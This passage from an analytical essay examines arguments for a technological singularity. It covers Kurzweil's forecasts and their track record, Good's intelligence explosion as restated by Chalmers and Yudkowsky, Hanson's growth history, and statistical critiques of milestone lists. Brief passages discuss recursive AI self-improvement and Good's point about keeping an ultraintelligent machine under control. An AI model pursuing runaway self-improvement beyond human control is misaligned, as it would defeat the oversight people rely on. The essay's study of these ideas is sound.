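Economists have tended to avoid explosive equations too. Sandberg describes two papers in which a model of knowledge is acceptable only if knowledge never reaches infinity in the future and never falls to zero at a finite date in the past. To meet both conditions, *φ* must equal exactly 1. Sandberg objects that a model can describe the next few decades well without holding for all time. If a formula predicts growth to infinity, some factor missing from it will take over first, but the formula may still describe the growth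 before that point correctly.

Another of Moravec's models raises a different doubt, about whether past computing trends are evidence of feedback. Moravec assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computing power, which is also Kurzweil's view of innovation. If a fixed number of people add knowledge at a steady pace without help from computers, computing power grows exponentially, so Moore's law could arise without accelerating returns. If computers then take over the research, computing power in the same model reaches infinity at a finite date, so a lack of feedback in the past doesn't rule out strong feedback later.

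The survey also covers the economist Robin Hanson's rival reading of economic history. He fitted estimates of world output over two million years with three periods of steady exponential growth. Output doubled every 224,000 years in the hunting period, every 909 years in the farming period and every 6.3 years in the industrial period. A hyperbola fitted the data less well. On this reading, the growth rate occasionally jumps and then stays constant until the next jump, whereas Kurzweil's law requires it to keep rising between jumps.

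### How he reaches 2029 and 2045

The equations produce dates only when combined with an estimate of how much computing a brain does. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. In 2005 he used 10^16, his estimate for reproducing what each region of the brain does. He thought simulating every neuron and connection in detail would take about 10^19.

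He then fitted a double exponential to the cost of computing in the twentieth century and extended it. On this curve, $1,000 buys the capacity of one brain around 2023 and 10^26 calculations per second, his figure for ten billion brains, around 2049. He argued that even an error of several orders of magnitude in the brain estimate would shift the dates by only a few years. This is true on his curve, where $1,000 buys one brain's capacity in about 2031 if the correct figure is 10^19 calculations per second. But it depends on the doubling time continuing to shrink. His 2024 book gives a doubling time of about sixteen months, longer than the one year he gave earlier. If it stayed at sixteen months, a thousandfold error would shift the dates by 13 years. His old curve implied a gain of roughly 200,000-fold between 2005 and 2023, but he reports a gain of 11,200-fold.

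Kurzweil has always said that hardware is "necessary but not sufficient" for a mind. In 2001 he expected the software to come from copying the brain. Researchers would first scan frozen brains slice by slice, and by about 2030 they would send robots the size of blood cells through living ones. In 2005 he supported this prediction with trends in brain science, such as scanners whose resolution doubled every year. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, by the research group AI Impacts, reconstructs his reasoning and finds a gap. Kurzweil shows that knowledge of the brain was growing quickly, but he never compares that growth with hardware growth in years, so it is unclear why both should be ready by 2029.

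Kurzweil's prediction for 2029 is that a machine will pass the Turing test. He has a bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules that he considers much harder than the usual ones. He thinks a machine able to pass would have to hide how far it exceeds people at many tasks, since instant answers to hard mathematical problems would give it away. For years this date looked extreme. Kurzweil cites a 2018 survey in which AI experts expected human-level machines around 2060. By May 2022 the estimate on the forecasting website Metaculus had moved to 2029, and it later moved as early as 2026.

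Those forecasters changed their minds because of large language models, which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text. Nobody built them by scanning a brain. So the forecast for 2029 may come true by a method that Kurzweil did not argue for, which would support his general expectation that people will find uses for cheap computing more than it would support his specific reasoning in 2005.

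Kurzweil gets the date of 2045 from a separate calculation, which AI Impacts sets out. He projects that in the early 2030s $1,000 will buy 10^17 calculations per second and the world will spend a trillion dollars a year on computing. Each year's new machines will therefore add 10^26 calculations per second, as much as all human brains together. Kurzweil does not consider that profound enough to be the Singularity. He places the Singularity in the mid-2040s, when he calculates that $1,000 will buy 10^26 calculations per second and each year's new machines will add a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

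AI Impacts finds no reason for Kurzweil's threshold of a billion times humanity's computation, and asks why matching the whole of humanity in the early 2030s would not already be disruptive. On the curve in the appendix, with spending fixed at a trillion dollars, a threshold of a million times would give about 2042, a billion 2049 and a trillion 2055. Raising the threshold from a million to a trillion therefore moves the date by only about 13 years, though the curve puts Kurzweil's own threshold four years after 2045. A larger problem is that the comparison counts calculations, and a billion times as many calculations need not bring a billion times the ability, or any particular change in human life.

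In 2024 Kurzweil kept the date of 2045 but now described it as the point by which people will have extended their own minds many millions-fold. He expects them to do this in the 2030s and 2040s by linking the upper layers of the brain's cortex to computers in the cloud. That requires safe, high-capacity connections to living brains, which cheap computing alone does not provide.

### How his predictions for 2009 and 2019 turned out

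Kurzweil's 1999 book contained long lists of predictions for 2009 and 2019, which allow a test of his method that few futurists have faced. He reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 himself in The Kurzweil Library's *How My Predictions Are Faring*. In his reviews, he judged 127 of the 147 correct or, on another count, 102 of 108.

Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted an outside check on Kurzweil's predictions. He first judged ten picked at random and found five more or less true and four more or less false. Deciding that one person's opinion was not enough, he then split the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to judge them. Each worked down a randomly ordered list and marked statements as true, weakly true, undecidable, weakly false or false. They could count a prediction as true if it had come true by 2011. One volunteer judged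 all 172 statements, and together the nine made 531 judgments. Armstrong and colleagues report that 27% of these were true, 15% weakly true, 11% undecidable, 14% weakly false and 32% false.

A second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, was harsher. Armstrong published its results alongside the others in *Assessing Kurzweil*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, but gave them less weight because that group had not worked from random lists. In 2020 he repeated the exercise for 2019, with 34 volunteers making 3,078 judgments on 105 statements. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), an essay marking twenty years since the 2005 book, gives the totals as 24% accurate and 67% false.

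| Judges | Year of the predictions | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's own review | 2009 | 86% | 14% |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 24% | 67% |

A score of 42% is better than it sounds, because random guessing would have got fewer than half of these predictions right. One prediction for 2009 was that people would harvest unused computing power across the internet to create virtual supercomputers with the capacity of a human brain. However, many of the predictions tend to be right or wrong together, and nobody gave the same questions to other forecasters in 1999, so there is no other score to compare. Armstrong and colleagues call the result impressive but Kurzweil's self-assessment poor. They advise readers to trust his model of computing trends more than his judgment,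 since he does not seem to learn from his mistakes.

The wrong predictions follow a pattern. The 34 volunteers who judged the 2019 list were unanimous on only five statements, all of which they marked false. These concerned three-dimensional telephone calls and virtual touch, and included the prediction that people would often prefer virtual sex to physical sex. The volunteers gave their highest marks to the prediction that a human underclass would still exist, and to one about strong encryption and continuing political disputes over privacy. A reader who commented under *Assessing Kurzweil* in 2020 thought that Kurzweil overestimated changes in hardware and biology, such as chips made from carbon nanotubes, and did much better on software. Speech recognition and translation apps had arrived roughly as he described, though some only just in time.

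Some readers think Kurzweil's predictions are generally right but too early. If he is always early by a decade, the Singularity moves from 2045 to 2055. If everything takes twice as long as he expected in 2005, it moves to 2085. We can't tell from the volunteers' marks which is closer, because the volunteers recorded whether a prediction had come true by its date, not how long the late ones took. The delay may also vary by technology. Kurzweil's date for human-level AI depends mostly on software, where he has done best, while his date for the Singularity also depends on connecting computers to living brains, which requires the kinds of hardware and biology where he has done worst.

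## Good's intelligence explosion and how the three arguments differ

Kurzweil's dates depend on trends continuing for decades. I. J. Good reached an equally dramatic conclusion without extending any trend, in a few sentences of a long paper about the brain. He finished a first draft in April 1963, according to his note in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, a blog post that also reprints the main passage.

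### Good's argument

The reasoning has four steps.

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

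Good concluded that people need never invent anything after the first such machine.

The third step leaves out part of the argument, because a machine could be a better designer than any person and still be unable to improve on itself. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) supplies the missing part in *The Singularity*. Suppose that people design the first ultraintelligent machine. Because it is a better designer than they are, it can design a better machine than any they could. The first machine is one that they could design, so it can design a better machine than itself. This works only if a better machine is possible and the first machine is capable of designing it.

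Good also compares the machine with any one person, although nobody designs a modern computer alone. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks this matters less than it seems because large groups combine their abilities badly. He cites a chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat a team called The World. A reader who commented on *New report*, Yudkowsky's summary of the paper, still wondered whether people would set the pace of AI progress until a machine outdid the most capable group of them. Yudkowsky also thinks Good's starting point is much higher than necessary, because a machine that was good at improving AI but poor at many other things might be enough to start the process.

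Good added the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", which Chalmers and Yudkowsky both leave out when they quote him. He found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction. The condition is awkward because a machine that gives honest instructions for its own control must already be cooperative. Vinge objected that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. Good evidently also thought it dangerous to do without an ultraintelligent machine, since he opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building one early.

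In a passage from the paper quoted on organism.earth, Good also predicted that someone would more likely than not build the machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but none of the four steps includes a date, so the failed forecast doesn't refute the argument. He was more accurate in expecting the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which fairly describes today's leading AI systems.

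### Chalmers's version

Chalmers restates the argument so that opponents have to say which premise they reject. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for a superintelligence. He suggests that an AI++ should be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are that

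- there will be AI before long (the equivalence premise);
- if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after (the extension premise);
- if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after (the amplification premise).

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. In 2010 he thought human-level AI was more likely than not to arrive before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years.

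He has two arguments for the equivalence premise. One is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. An opponent could reply that evolution needed enormous luck, or a history too complicated to repeat.

The extension premise depends on how people build the first AI. Copying a brain more accurately would not produce a cleverer brain, but engineers can usually improve a learning algorithm or train it for longer. Chalmers expects the first AI either to come from an improvable method or to help people find one.

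Chalmers's amplification premise depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose that each machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself. After 49 generations, the latest machine is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first, but at two years per generation this would take 98 years. Chalmers therefore distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described in 1985. If each generation also works twice as fast as the last, the generations take two years, one year, six months and so on, and all 49 arrive in under four years.

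Falling returns would have the opposite effect. If the first improvement is 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on, no machine would ever be more than about 21% more intelligent than the one that started the series. Chalmers considers this perhaps the most serious obstacle within the argument itself. He replies that even small differences in design ability seem to matter greatly, since Alan Turing could design a computer and an average person could design nothing of importance. This is weak support for a proportionality thesis, because it is a single case and compares people on either side of a threshold, which is little evidence of what a further 10% would bring.

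In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) argues that the growth assumptions are scientifically implausible and that Chalmers's defence does not overcome the case for scepticism. Earlier critics had mostly said little about these assumptions. In his 2012 reply to 26 commentaries on his article, Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none had focused on the proportionality thesis.

Chalmers adds "absent defeaters" to every premise. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. It might be a circumstance, such as a nuclear war or an energy shortage. Defeaters can also be motivational, as when people ban the research or a machine decides that creating a successor is not in its interest. He thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely. When he discussed them at the West Point military academy, the consensus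 was that the US government would not prevent the research, for fear that a foreign power would get there first.

Chalmers counts something as a defeater only if it stops machines from using an ability they have. Falling returns don't qualify, because machines that cannot design better successors lack the ability altogether. He needs this restriction because if "defeater" covered everything that could prevent superintelligence, his conclusion would be trivially true.

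He also shows that the argument does not need a single quantity called intelligence. It needs one ability that increases itself, such as programming, and other abilities that rise with it. How many would do so is an open question, since a machine might keep improving at programming and science without getting any better at settling wars.

### What each improvement yields

A mind uses its ability to become more able, then uses the extra ability to improve again. The outcome depends on how large each gain is compared with the one before, which Yudkowsky calls the return on cognitive reinvestment.

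A simple model shows why. Let a machine's ability start at 100, let the first round of improvement add 10, and let each later round add *k* times as much as the previous round. After *n* rounds its ability is

100 + 10(1 + *k* + *k*² + … + *k*^(*n*−1)).

If *k* is below 1, the sum in brackets never exceeds 1/(1 − *k*), so ability approaches a ceiling of 100 + 10/(1 − *k*). If *k* equals 1, every round adds another 10. If *k* is above 1, the gains grow exponentially from round to round.

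| Round | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 0.9 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 1.1 | *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 5 | 119 | 141 | 150 | 161 | 410 |
| 10 | 120 | 165 | 200 | 259 | 10,330 |
| 20 | 120 | 188 | 300 | 673 | 10.5 million |
| 50 | 120 | 199 | 600 | 11,739 | about 10^16 |

All five machines make the same first improvement, so seeing an AI system improve itself once would reveal almost nothing about the level it will eventually reach. Even after five rounds, the machine that will never reach 200 is not far behind the one that will pass 11,000.

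The table counts rounds, but the length of a round matters as much as *k*. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow only because it depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that emerged after a delay. If immediate neutrons alone had produced the same multiplication, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

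An AI system that improves by rewriting its software can likewise finish a round much sooner than one that has to wait for a chip factory. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes feedback loops through software, chip technology and chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays and will probably be the first that AI systems can run without people. The production loop has the longest delays, because someone has to build the factories.

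Suppose the first round takes a year and a machine with twice the ability finishes a round in half the time. With *k* = 1.1, fifty rounds take 10.9 years, and the formula reaches infinity after 11. With *k* = 1, equal steps arrive ever more quickly, which turns steady progress into roughly exponential growth of about 10% a year. With *k* = 0.9, the machine approaches its ceiling of 200 sooner but never passes it, because finishing rounds faster doesn't stop the gain per round from shrinking.

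Yudkowsky describes three possible futures. In an "intelligence fizzle", *k* is below 1. The argument for it is that most hard problems require exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance. If returns rise only with the logarithm of the work put in, for example, a million units of work might bring a return of 6, and reinvesting those 6 units would raise the return to 6.000003. In "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above 1, and AI speeds up a world economy that already grows exponentially as people reinvest what they discover. In an "intelligence explosion", *k* is well above 1 and the rounds are short. He expects any particular self-improving system either to stall without outside help or to grow rapidly, with only a narrow range of cases in between.

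In his account of the explosion, the AI becomes able to predict protein structures and uses this ability to build molecular machinery and faster computers. AlphaFold, a specialised program from Google DeepMind, largely solved the prediction problem in 2020 without redesigning itself. Ordinary engineering can therefore produce a feat that sounds like a sign of runaway self-improvement.

More hardware could also change *k*. Fermi's team raised the multiplication factor of its pile by adding more uranium bricks of the same kind. Yudkowsky thinks more computers might raise *k* for an AI system, because each better algorithm helps more on a bigger machine. He sees no way to estimate how likely this is.

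Another difficulty is that *k* depends on the scale used to measure ability. In the column for *k* = 1.1, ability rises by exactly 10% a round. On a logarithmic scale, the same machine makes equal gains every round, so *k* is 1. Chalmers concedes that almost any measure on which the argument succeeds can be rescaled into one on which it fails. He asks for a measure that fits what people ordinarily mean by much greater intelligence. In practice, that means checking the score against what machines can do, such as the problems they solve or the time they save.

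### Three schools and three arguments

Yudkowsky had complained earlier that writers mixed different ideas of the singularity together. In a 2007 post on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) blog, he sorted these ideas into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one.

- *Accelerating change* is the school of Kurzweil. Its core claim is that technology feeds on itself, so people who judge by the recent past will expect too little change. The strong claim is that progress follows curves smooth enough to date future inventions.
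- The *event horizon* is Vinge's idea. Its core claim is that minds smarter than human ones will make the future different in kind. The strong claim is that nobody less intelligent than those minds can predict anything about it.
- The *intelligence explosion* is the view of Good and of Yudkowsky himself. Its core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so technology that increases intelligence closes a loop. The strong claim is that each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size, until the process arrives at superintelligence.

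The three arguments' core claims support each other, but their strong claims conflict. Extending today's computing trend to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman AI, assumes that the future remains predictable and that superhuman engineers would work at the pace of human ones. It is similarly inconsistent to use a curve of milestones to date the arrival of an unknowable mind and then describe what that mind will do.

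Yudkowsky once put the second half of this objection to Kurzweil in person. He asked why Kurzweil's graph of computing power kept to the same trend even after a $1,000 computer had a billion times the power of a brain. Kurzweil answered that superintelligence would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thinks this gets the causes backwards, because the trend depends on who does the work and should change when the engineers change. If human engineers double computing speed every eighteen months, then engineers who run on those computers should need less and less time for each doubling, as in Solomonoff's speed explosion. Yudkowsky does not offer this as a forecast, and he expects better algorithms to matter more than better chips.

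The argument from accelerating evolution belongs mostly to the first school, though it covers a much longer period. The computer scientist Schmidhuber (2012) gives an example limited to human history. He observes that the gaps between the most notable events of the past 40,000 years seem to shrink exponentially, reaching zero within a few decades, and asks whether this is only an effect of how people remember the past. According to *Against the singularity hypothesis*, any singularity hypothesis must name a quantity, claim that its growth will accelerate, and claim that this will produce a break in human history. The three arguments already differ in the quantity they name.

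| | Accelerating evolution | Kurzweil's law | Good's argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| What grows | Complexity, or the rate of milestones | The power of technology, above all computing per dollar | The intelligence of machines |
| What drives it | Each stage's products help to bring about the next | People use better technology to make better technology, and spend more on it | Machines design better designers |
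| Timescale | Billions of years, shrinking to decades | For computing, about a century of data extended by decades | Begins only when a machine is good enough at design, then takes days to decades |
| Evidence used | Lists of milestones | Mainly the price and speed of computers | Returns on past improvements to brains and programs |
| Does a date follow? | Only from a curve fitted to the milestones | Yes, with added assumptions about brains | No |
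| Smooth or sudden? | Steps at shrinking intervals | Smooth | A change of pace when machines take over design, gradual if *k* is close to 1 |
| What would refute it? | Milestones chosen without the theory in mind that do not come faster | A lasting slowdown in computing that no new method ends | Machines that outdo people at designing AI but whose successive gains keep shrinking |

Good's argument does not depend on a long history of acceleration. It would be just as strong if the major steps in the history of life had come at random intervals, or if technology had advanced at a constant rate since the Stone Age. Chalmers appeals to evolution, but only to show that unguided processes can produce human-level intelligence. That point holds however long evolution took and whether or not it sped up.

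A long acceleration also does not establish Good's feedback. People with much the same brains made all the technological progress in recorded history. They reinvested their gains in tools, schools and larger populations, but could not enlarge or rewire their brains. Kremer's feedback, for example, increased the number of inventors without making each one cleverer. This history is compatible with any value of *k* for machines that redesign themselves. Past acceleration may help explain how people became able to build the first such machine, but it does not determine how much better the next one will be.

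Yudkowsky also doubts that a single law governs growth of this kind, because different investments have brought very different returns. Exponentially more computing gives a fixed chess program only steady gains in playing strength. Better chess software has helped far more. Deep Rybka 3 was rated about 500 points above IBM's Deep Blue while running on about a fifth of the computing power. Intel spent exponentially more on research and got exponentially faster chips. The number of scientific papers also grew exponentially, yet by one estimate a broad measure of American productivity grew more slowly after 1970 than before. These facts are a problem for any claim that life, culture and technology share one law of acceleration, and for confident estimates of *k*.

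### Human evolution as evidence

Yudkowsky takes his evidence for high returns from human evolution, but unlike people who count milestones, he only needs to show that brains did not become much harder to improve as they got better. By his rough dates, evolution took 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, to *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million years to get from there to *Homo sapiens*. If each improvement had been ten times as hard as the last, the second interval should have been far longer than the first.

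The obvious objection is that these are just fossils someone happened to name, and that the later step may have been smaller. Yudkowsky replies that brain size, tools and other traces also suggest a steady or slightly accelerating advance.

He also argues from the energy that brains use. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation allowed it to do the same work with 19%. If further thinking had been of little use, or if extra brain tissue had added little thinking, natural selection would have kept the saving and brains would have shrunk. Instead, they grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Better wiring must therefore have made additional tissue more valuable. This argument shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

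Selection for intelligence probably also became stronger as people relied more on their brains to compete. This could explain some of the apparent acceleration without any rise in the return on each change. But Yudkowsky thinks the mathematics of selection makes it unlikely that returns fell steeply. A new mutation that improves reproductive success by a fraction *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading through the whole population, and if it succeeds it takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations in a population of *N*. With an advantage of 3% and a population of 100,000, the chance is 6% and the time is 768 generations. With an advantage of 0.3%, the chance falls to 0.6% and the time rises to nearly 7,700 generations. If each improvement to the brain had been much less useful than the last, brain evolution would have almost stopped.

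This is a good argument about reproductive success, which is different from intelligence. Yudkowsky remarks that John von Neumann had only one child. If people preferred the cleverest mates, a slight mental advantage might also have brought large reproductive rewards, so selection could have stayed strong while the gains in ability became small.

Another possibility, which Yudkowsky discusses at length, is that humans pulled ahead of chimpanzees through gains that can happen only once. Once people could speak, they accumulated knowledge over generations, and they can't repeat that gain by inventing language again. Yudkowsky replies that a species as young as ours is unlikely to have already got nearly everything out of this change. The printing press brought large gains long after speech, and AI systems could copy whole skills to one another. These are reasonable grounds for expecting more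 gains, but fossils and brain sizes can't show how large they would be.

This evidence also doesn't directly support Good's argument, because natural selection improved brains from outside and did not become a better designer as they improved. Yudkowsky infers that if a blind process could make steady progress, a designer that improves as it works should make faster progress. He also argues that engineers can reach designs that evolution hardly ever finds, such as the freely rotating wheel. The inference seems sound for a machine that is already a capable designer and faces a problem of similar difficulty, but the record of human evolution can't establish either condition.

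Robin Hanson, the economist who divides economic history into periods of steady exponential growth, objects to forecasting from the inner workings of a case, because people who do so tend to be less accurate than people who ask how similar cases turned out. Students predicting when they will finish their Christmas shopping, for example, would predict better by recalling when they finished last year. Hanson therefore compares the arrival of advanced AI with earlier jumps in growth, which he associates with animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He thinks that people should test new theoretical concepts on familiar cases before relying on them for unfamiliar ones, and that Yudkowsky's "returns on cognitive reinvestment" had passed no such test.

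After the last two jumps in Hanson's data, the economy doubled about 250 and 140 times as fast as before. Another jump of similar size would cut a doubling time of 6.3 years to between nine and sixteen days. Hanson himself suggested a week to a month, and in an earlier paper a month to a year. He imagined an economy of "ems", software copies of scanned human brains. Firms could run as many ems as they could afford.

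Yudkowsky replied that a curve is a safe guide only while its causes stay the same, a point the economist Robert Lucas had made in 1976. Economists had observed that unemployment fell when inflation rose, but the relationship shifted once the central bank tried to exploit it, because employers and workers changed their expectations. Copying human-level minds increases the number of thinkers, but AI could also make them faster, larger and better designed. Yudkowsky thinks better design matters most, since no number of chimpanzees can do a human's intellectual work. Hanson answered that leaving such factors out of a model did not mean he considered them negligible.

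Yudkowsky also complains that everyone who reasons from similar cases picks different ones. Kurzweil chooses computing trends, Hanson chooses farming and industry, and one online commenter chose beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which has come true. But Yudkowsky admits his own model yields only vague, qualitative predictions.

Hanson is more sceptical than Yudkowsky about runaway machines, but his view is closer to the argument from accelerating evolution because he relies on a handful of jumps since the first animal brains. Yudkowsky seems right that a curve produced by human engineers need not hold for smarter ones, but Hanson also seems right that this alone does not determine the new curve. AI systems now do part of the work of AI research, so measurements of how much they speed it up are better evidence about *k* than fossils or the history of farming.

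## Do the great transitions really come ever faster?

The claim that the major steps of evolution have come at ever shorter intervals rests on lists of milestones, such as fire, farming, the printing press and the internet. Few people dispute the order of these events. But any such list has to leave out nearly everything that ever happened, and the gaps between milestones depend on which events the list includes.

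### Three lists

Some of Kurzweil's best-known charts use a list by Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecasting consultant. Modis (2002) explains in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that he began with 20 milestones from a brainstorming session with colleagues. Critics suspected that the choice was biased, so he gathered thirteen lists with a total of 302 dates. They included timelines from the American Museum of Natural History and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and the "cosmic calendar" in which the astronomer Carl Sagan compressed the history of the universe into one year. The biochemist Paul Boyer, a Nobel laureate, contributed a list, and Modis added the dates to it. The thirteenth list was Modis's own, which he included partly because the others covered little of the twentieth century.

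Modis then sorted the dates into time buckets that get wider the further back they lie, choosing the widths so that each bucket contained one cluster. He used the peak of each cluster as one of 28 "canonical" milestones. Kurzweil's 2005 chart shows all of them except the Big Bang.

This method lumps very different events together. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) lists a milestone at 430 million years ago that combines the burst of new animals in the Cambrian period with the first land plants, trees, insects, amphibians and reptiles. Another combines the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs with the first primates, giving an average date of 55 million years ago, about 11 million years after the asteroid struck. A third reads "Zero and decimals invented, Rome falls, Moslem conquest".

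Alexander Panov, a physicist at Moscow State University, presented a separate list in 2003 of 20 "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991. He calculated that each phase was on average 2.67 times shorter than the one before. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (Korotayev, 2018) prints both lists in full. The comparison below covers the same period in both lists, with similar dates side by side.

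| Modis | Panov |
|---|---|
| First mammals, birds and dinosaurs, 210 million years ago | Reptiles take over the land, 235 million years ago |
| First flowering plants, 139 million | – |
| First primates, asteroid impact, 54.6 million | Mammals take over the land, 66 million |
| First hominids, 28.5 million | Many new kinds of ape, 22.5 million |
| First orangutan, 16.5 million | – |
| Chimpanzees and humans diverge, 5.1 million | Human line separates from the other apes, 4.4 million |
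| First stone tools, 2.2 million | First stone tools, 1.8 million |
| *Homo sapiens*, 555,000 | Fire, *Homo erectus*, 650,000 |
| Fire, *Homo heidelbergensis*, 325,000 | Standardised stone tools, 400,000 |
| Human DNA types diverge, 200,000 | – |

Jürgen Schmidhuber's series covers only about the last 40,000 years and is the most regular of the three. In *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (Schmidhuber, 2007), he counts back from 2040 in human lifetimes of 80 years and finds a turning point at each power of two. Modern humans spread out of Africa 512 lifetimes before 2040. The bow and arrow came at 256 lifetimes, farming at 128, writing at 64 and the ancient Greeks at 32. The first commercial computers came at one lifetime, and the personal computer and the World Wide Web at half a lifetime.

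He allows each date an error of not much more than 10%, but some entries are off by much more. The turning point at eight lifetimes should fall within 64 years of 1400. His entry for it includes the Mongol Empire, which was largest in the thirteenth century, and the Reformation, which began in 1517.

### One curve for two lists

Andrey Korotayev works in "big history", which studies the past from the Big Bang to the present as one story. He turned the gaps between milestones into rates, so that a gap of 100 years becomes a rate of 0.01 milestones a year, and looked for the curve that fitted them best. For Modis's list he found

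*y* = 2.054/(2029 − *t*),

where *t* is the date and *y* is the number of milestones per year. For Panov's list the curve was nearly the same, with 1.886 on top, an end date of 2027 and an exponent of 1.01 on the time remaining. The statistic R², which equals 1 when a curve reproduces all the variation in the data, was 0.9989 for the first list and 0.9991 for the second.

According to the first formula, the rate of milestones rises tenfold whenever the time remaining before 2029 falls to a tenth of what it was. The formula gives about one milestone per billion years when two billion years remained, one per thousand years when two thousand remained, and one per century around 1829.

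This makes the growth hyperbolic. If it were exponential, every tenfold rise would take the same number of years. On Korotayev's curve, one such rise took 1.8 billion years, the next 180 million and the one after that 18 million. Korotayev therefore criticises Kurzweil for calling the pattern exponential and for overlooking the mathematical singularity in his own chart.

The two descriptions differ less than they seem to, because Modis plotted his values against the number of each milestone (first, second, third) instead of its date. If every gap is half as long as the one before, the rate doubles with each milestone. That growth is exponential when plotted against milestone numbers but hyperbolic when plotted against dates, which means the rate would become infinite by a specific date.

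Korotayev says that when he first saw both lists, he seriously doubted the choice of events, their descriptions and their dates. He changed his mind because the lists produced such similar curves. Modis and Panov did not know of each other's work and had no source in common. Modis used works in English, while 27 of Panov's 30 references were in Russian. Neither had tried to fit this equation. The events often do not match, and only the origin of life has nearly the same name and date in both lists. Korotayev argues that if two people read different books, pick different events and still arrive at the same curve, the curve must describe something real. He makes the same case again in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* (2024).

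### Any evenly spaced list gives this curve

There is another explanation for the agreement, and it needs only a few lines of algebra. Choose an end date and let *x* be the number of years left before it at some milestone. Suppose that the time left shrinks by a constant ratio *r* from each milestone to the next, where *r* is greater than 1. At the next milestone *x*/*r* years are left, so the gap between the two is

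*x* − *x*/*r* = *x*(*r* − 1)/*r*.

The rate is 1 divided by the gap:

*y* = [*r*/(*r* − 1)]/*x*.

This is exactly Korotayev's kind of hyperbola. Such milestones are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the time by the same factor. Any list with this spacing gives the same curve, whatever events it contains.

With a ratio of 2 and an end date of 2029, for instance, the dates could run like this:

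| Date | Years left | Years to the next date | Rate per year | Rate × years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1005 | 1,024 | 512 | 0.0020 | 2 |
| 1517 | 512 | 256 | 0.0039 | 2 |
| 1773 | 256 | 128 | 0.0078 | 2 |
| 1901 | 128 | 64 | 0.0156 | 2 |
| 1965 | 64 | 32 | 0.0313 | 2 |

Someone could put a royal wedding at each of these dates, and the formula *y* = 2/(2029 − *t*) would still fit perfectly.

The numerator depends only on the ratio. A ratio of 2 gives 2/*x*, very close to the result for Modis's list, in which each milestone leaves about half as much time as the one before. Panov's ratio of 2.67 gives 1.6/*x*. Korotayev's curve for Panov's list has a larger numerator, but its exponent of 1.01 makes it equal to about 1.7/*x* when 100,000 years are left.

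Korotayev's curve depends only on the dates in Modis's list, not on which event goes with which date. In the table that Modis prints, people invented agriculture 19,200 years ago and learned techniques for starting fire 11,000 years ago. Korotayev treats this as a misprint and swaps the two events, which leaves his curve unchanged.

An R² of 0.999 is also less impressive than it sounds. After the first mammals, the formula for Modis's list predicts a gap of about 102 million years until the next milestone, but the gap in the list is 71 million. After the first stone tools, it predicts 1.1 million years, but the gap is 1.6 million. Errors of this size barely affect R², because the fit compares logarithms of rates that differ by a factor of more than 100 million. The rate also can't fall far below the curve. The next milestone has to come before the end date, so the gap is always shorter than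 the time left and the rate is always above 1/*x*. Even for 27 dates scattered at random along a logarithmic scale from ten billion years ago to the present, R² would typically be about 0.97.

The calculated end date depends almost entirely on the last few milestones. Moving the end date by thirty years changes the time between it and the Cambrian milestone by less than one part in ten million. If the time left shrinks by a constant ratio, an end date can be calculated from three neighbouring milestones. Modis's milestones of 1775, 1900 and 1950 give 1983, while those of 1900, 1950 and 1995 give 2400. The last few milestones are also the weakest, since Modis gives the last hundred years as an example of a period in which a milestone rests on a single date. Panov and Korotayev used different methods on the same list and calculated end dates of 2004 and 2027, respectively.

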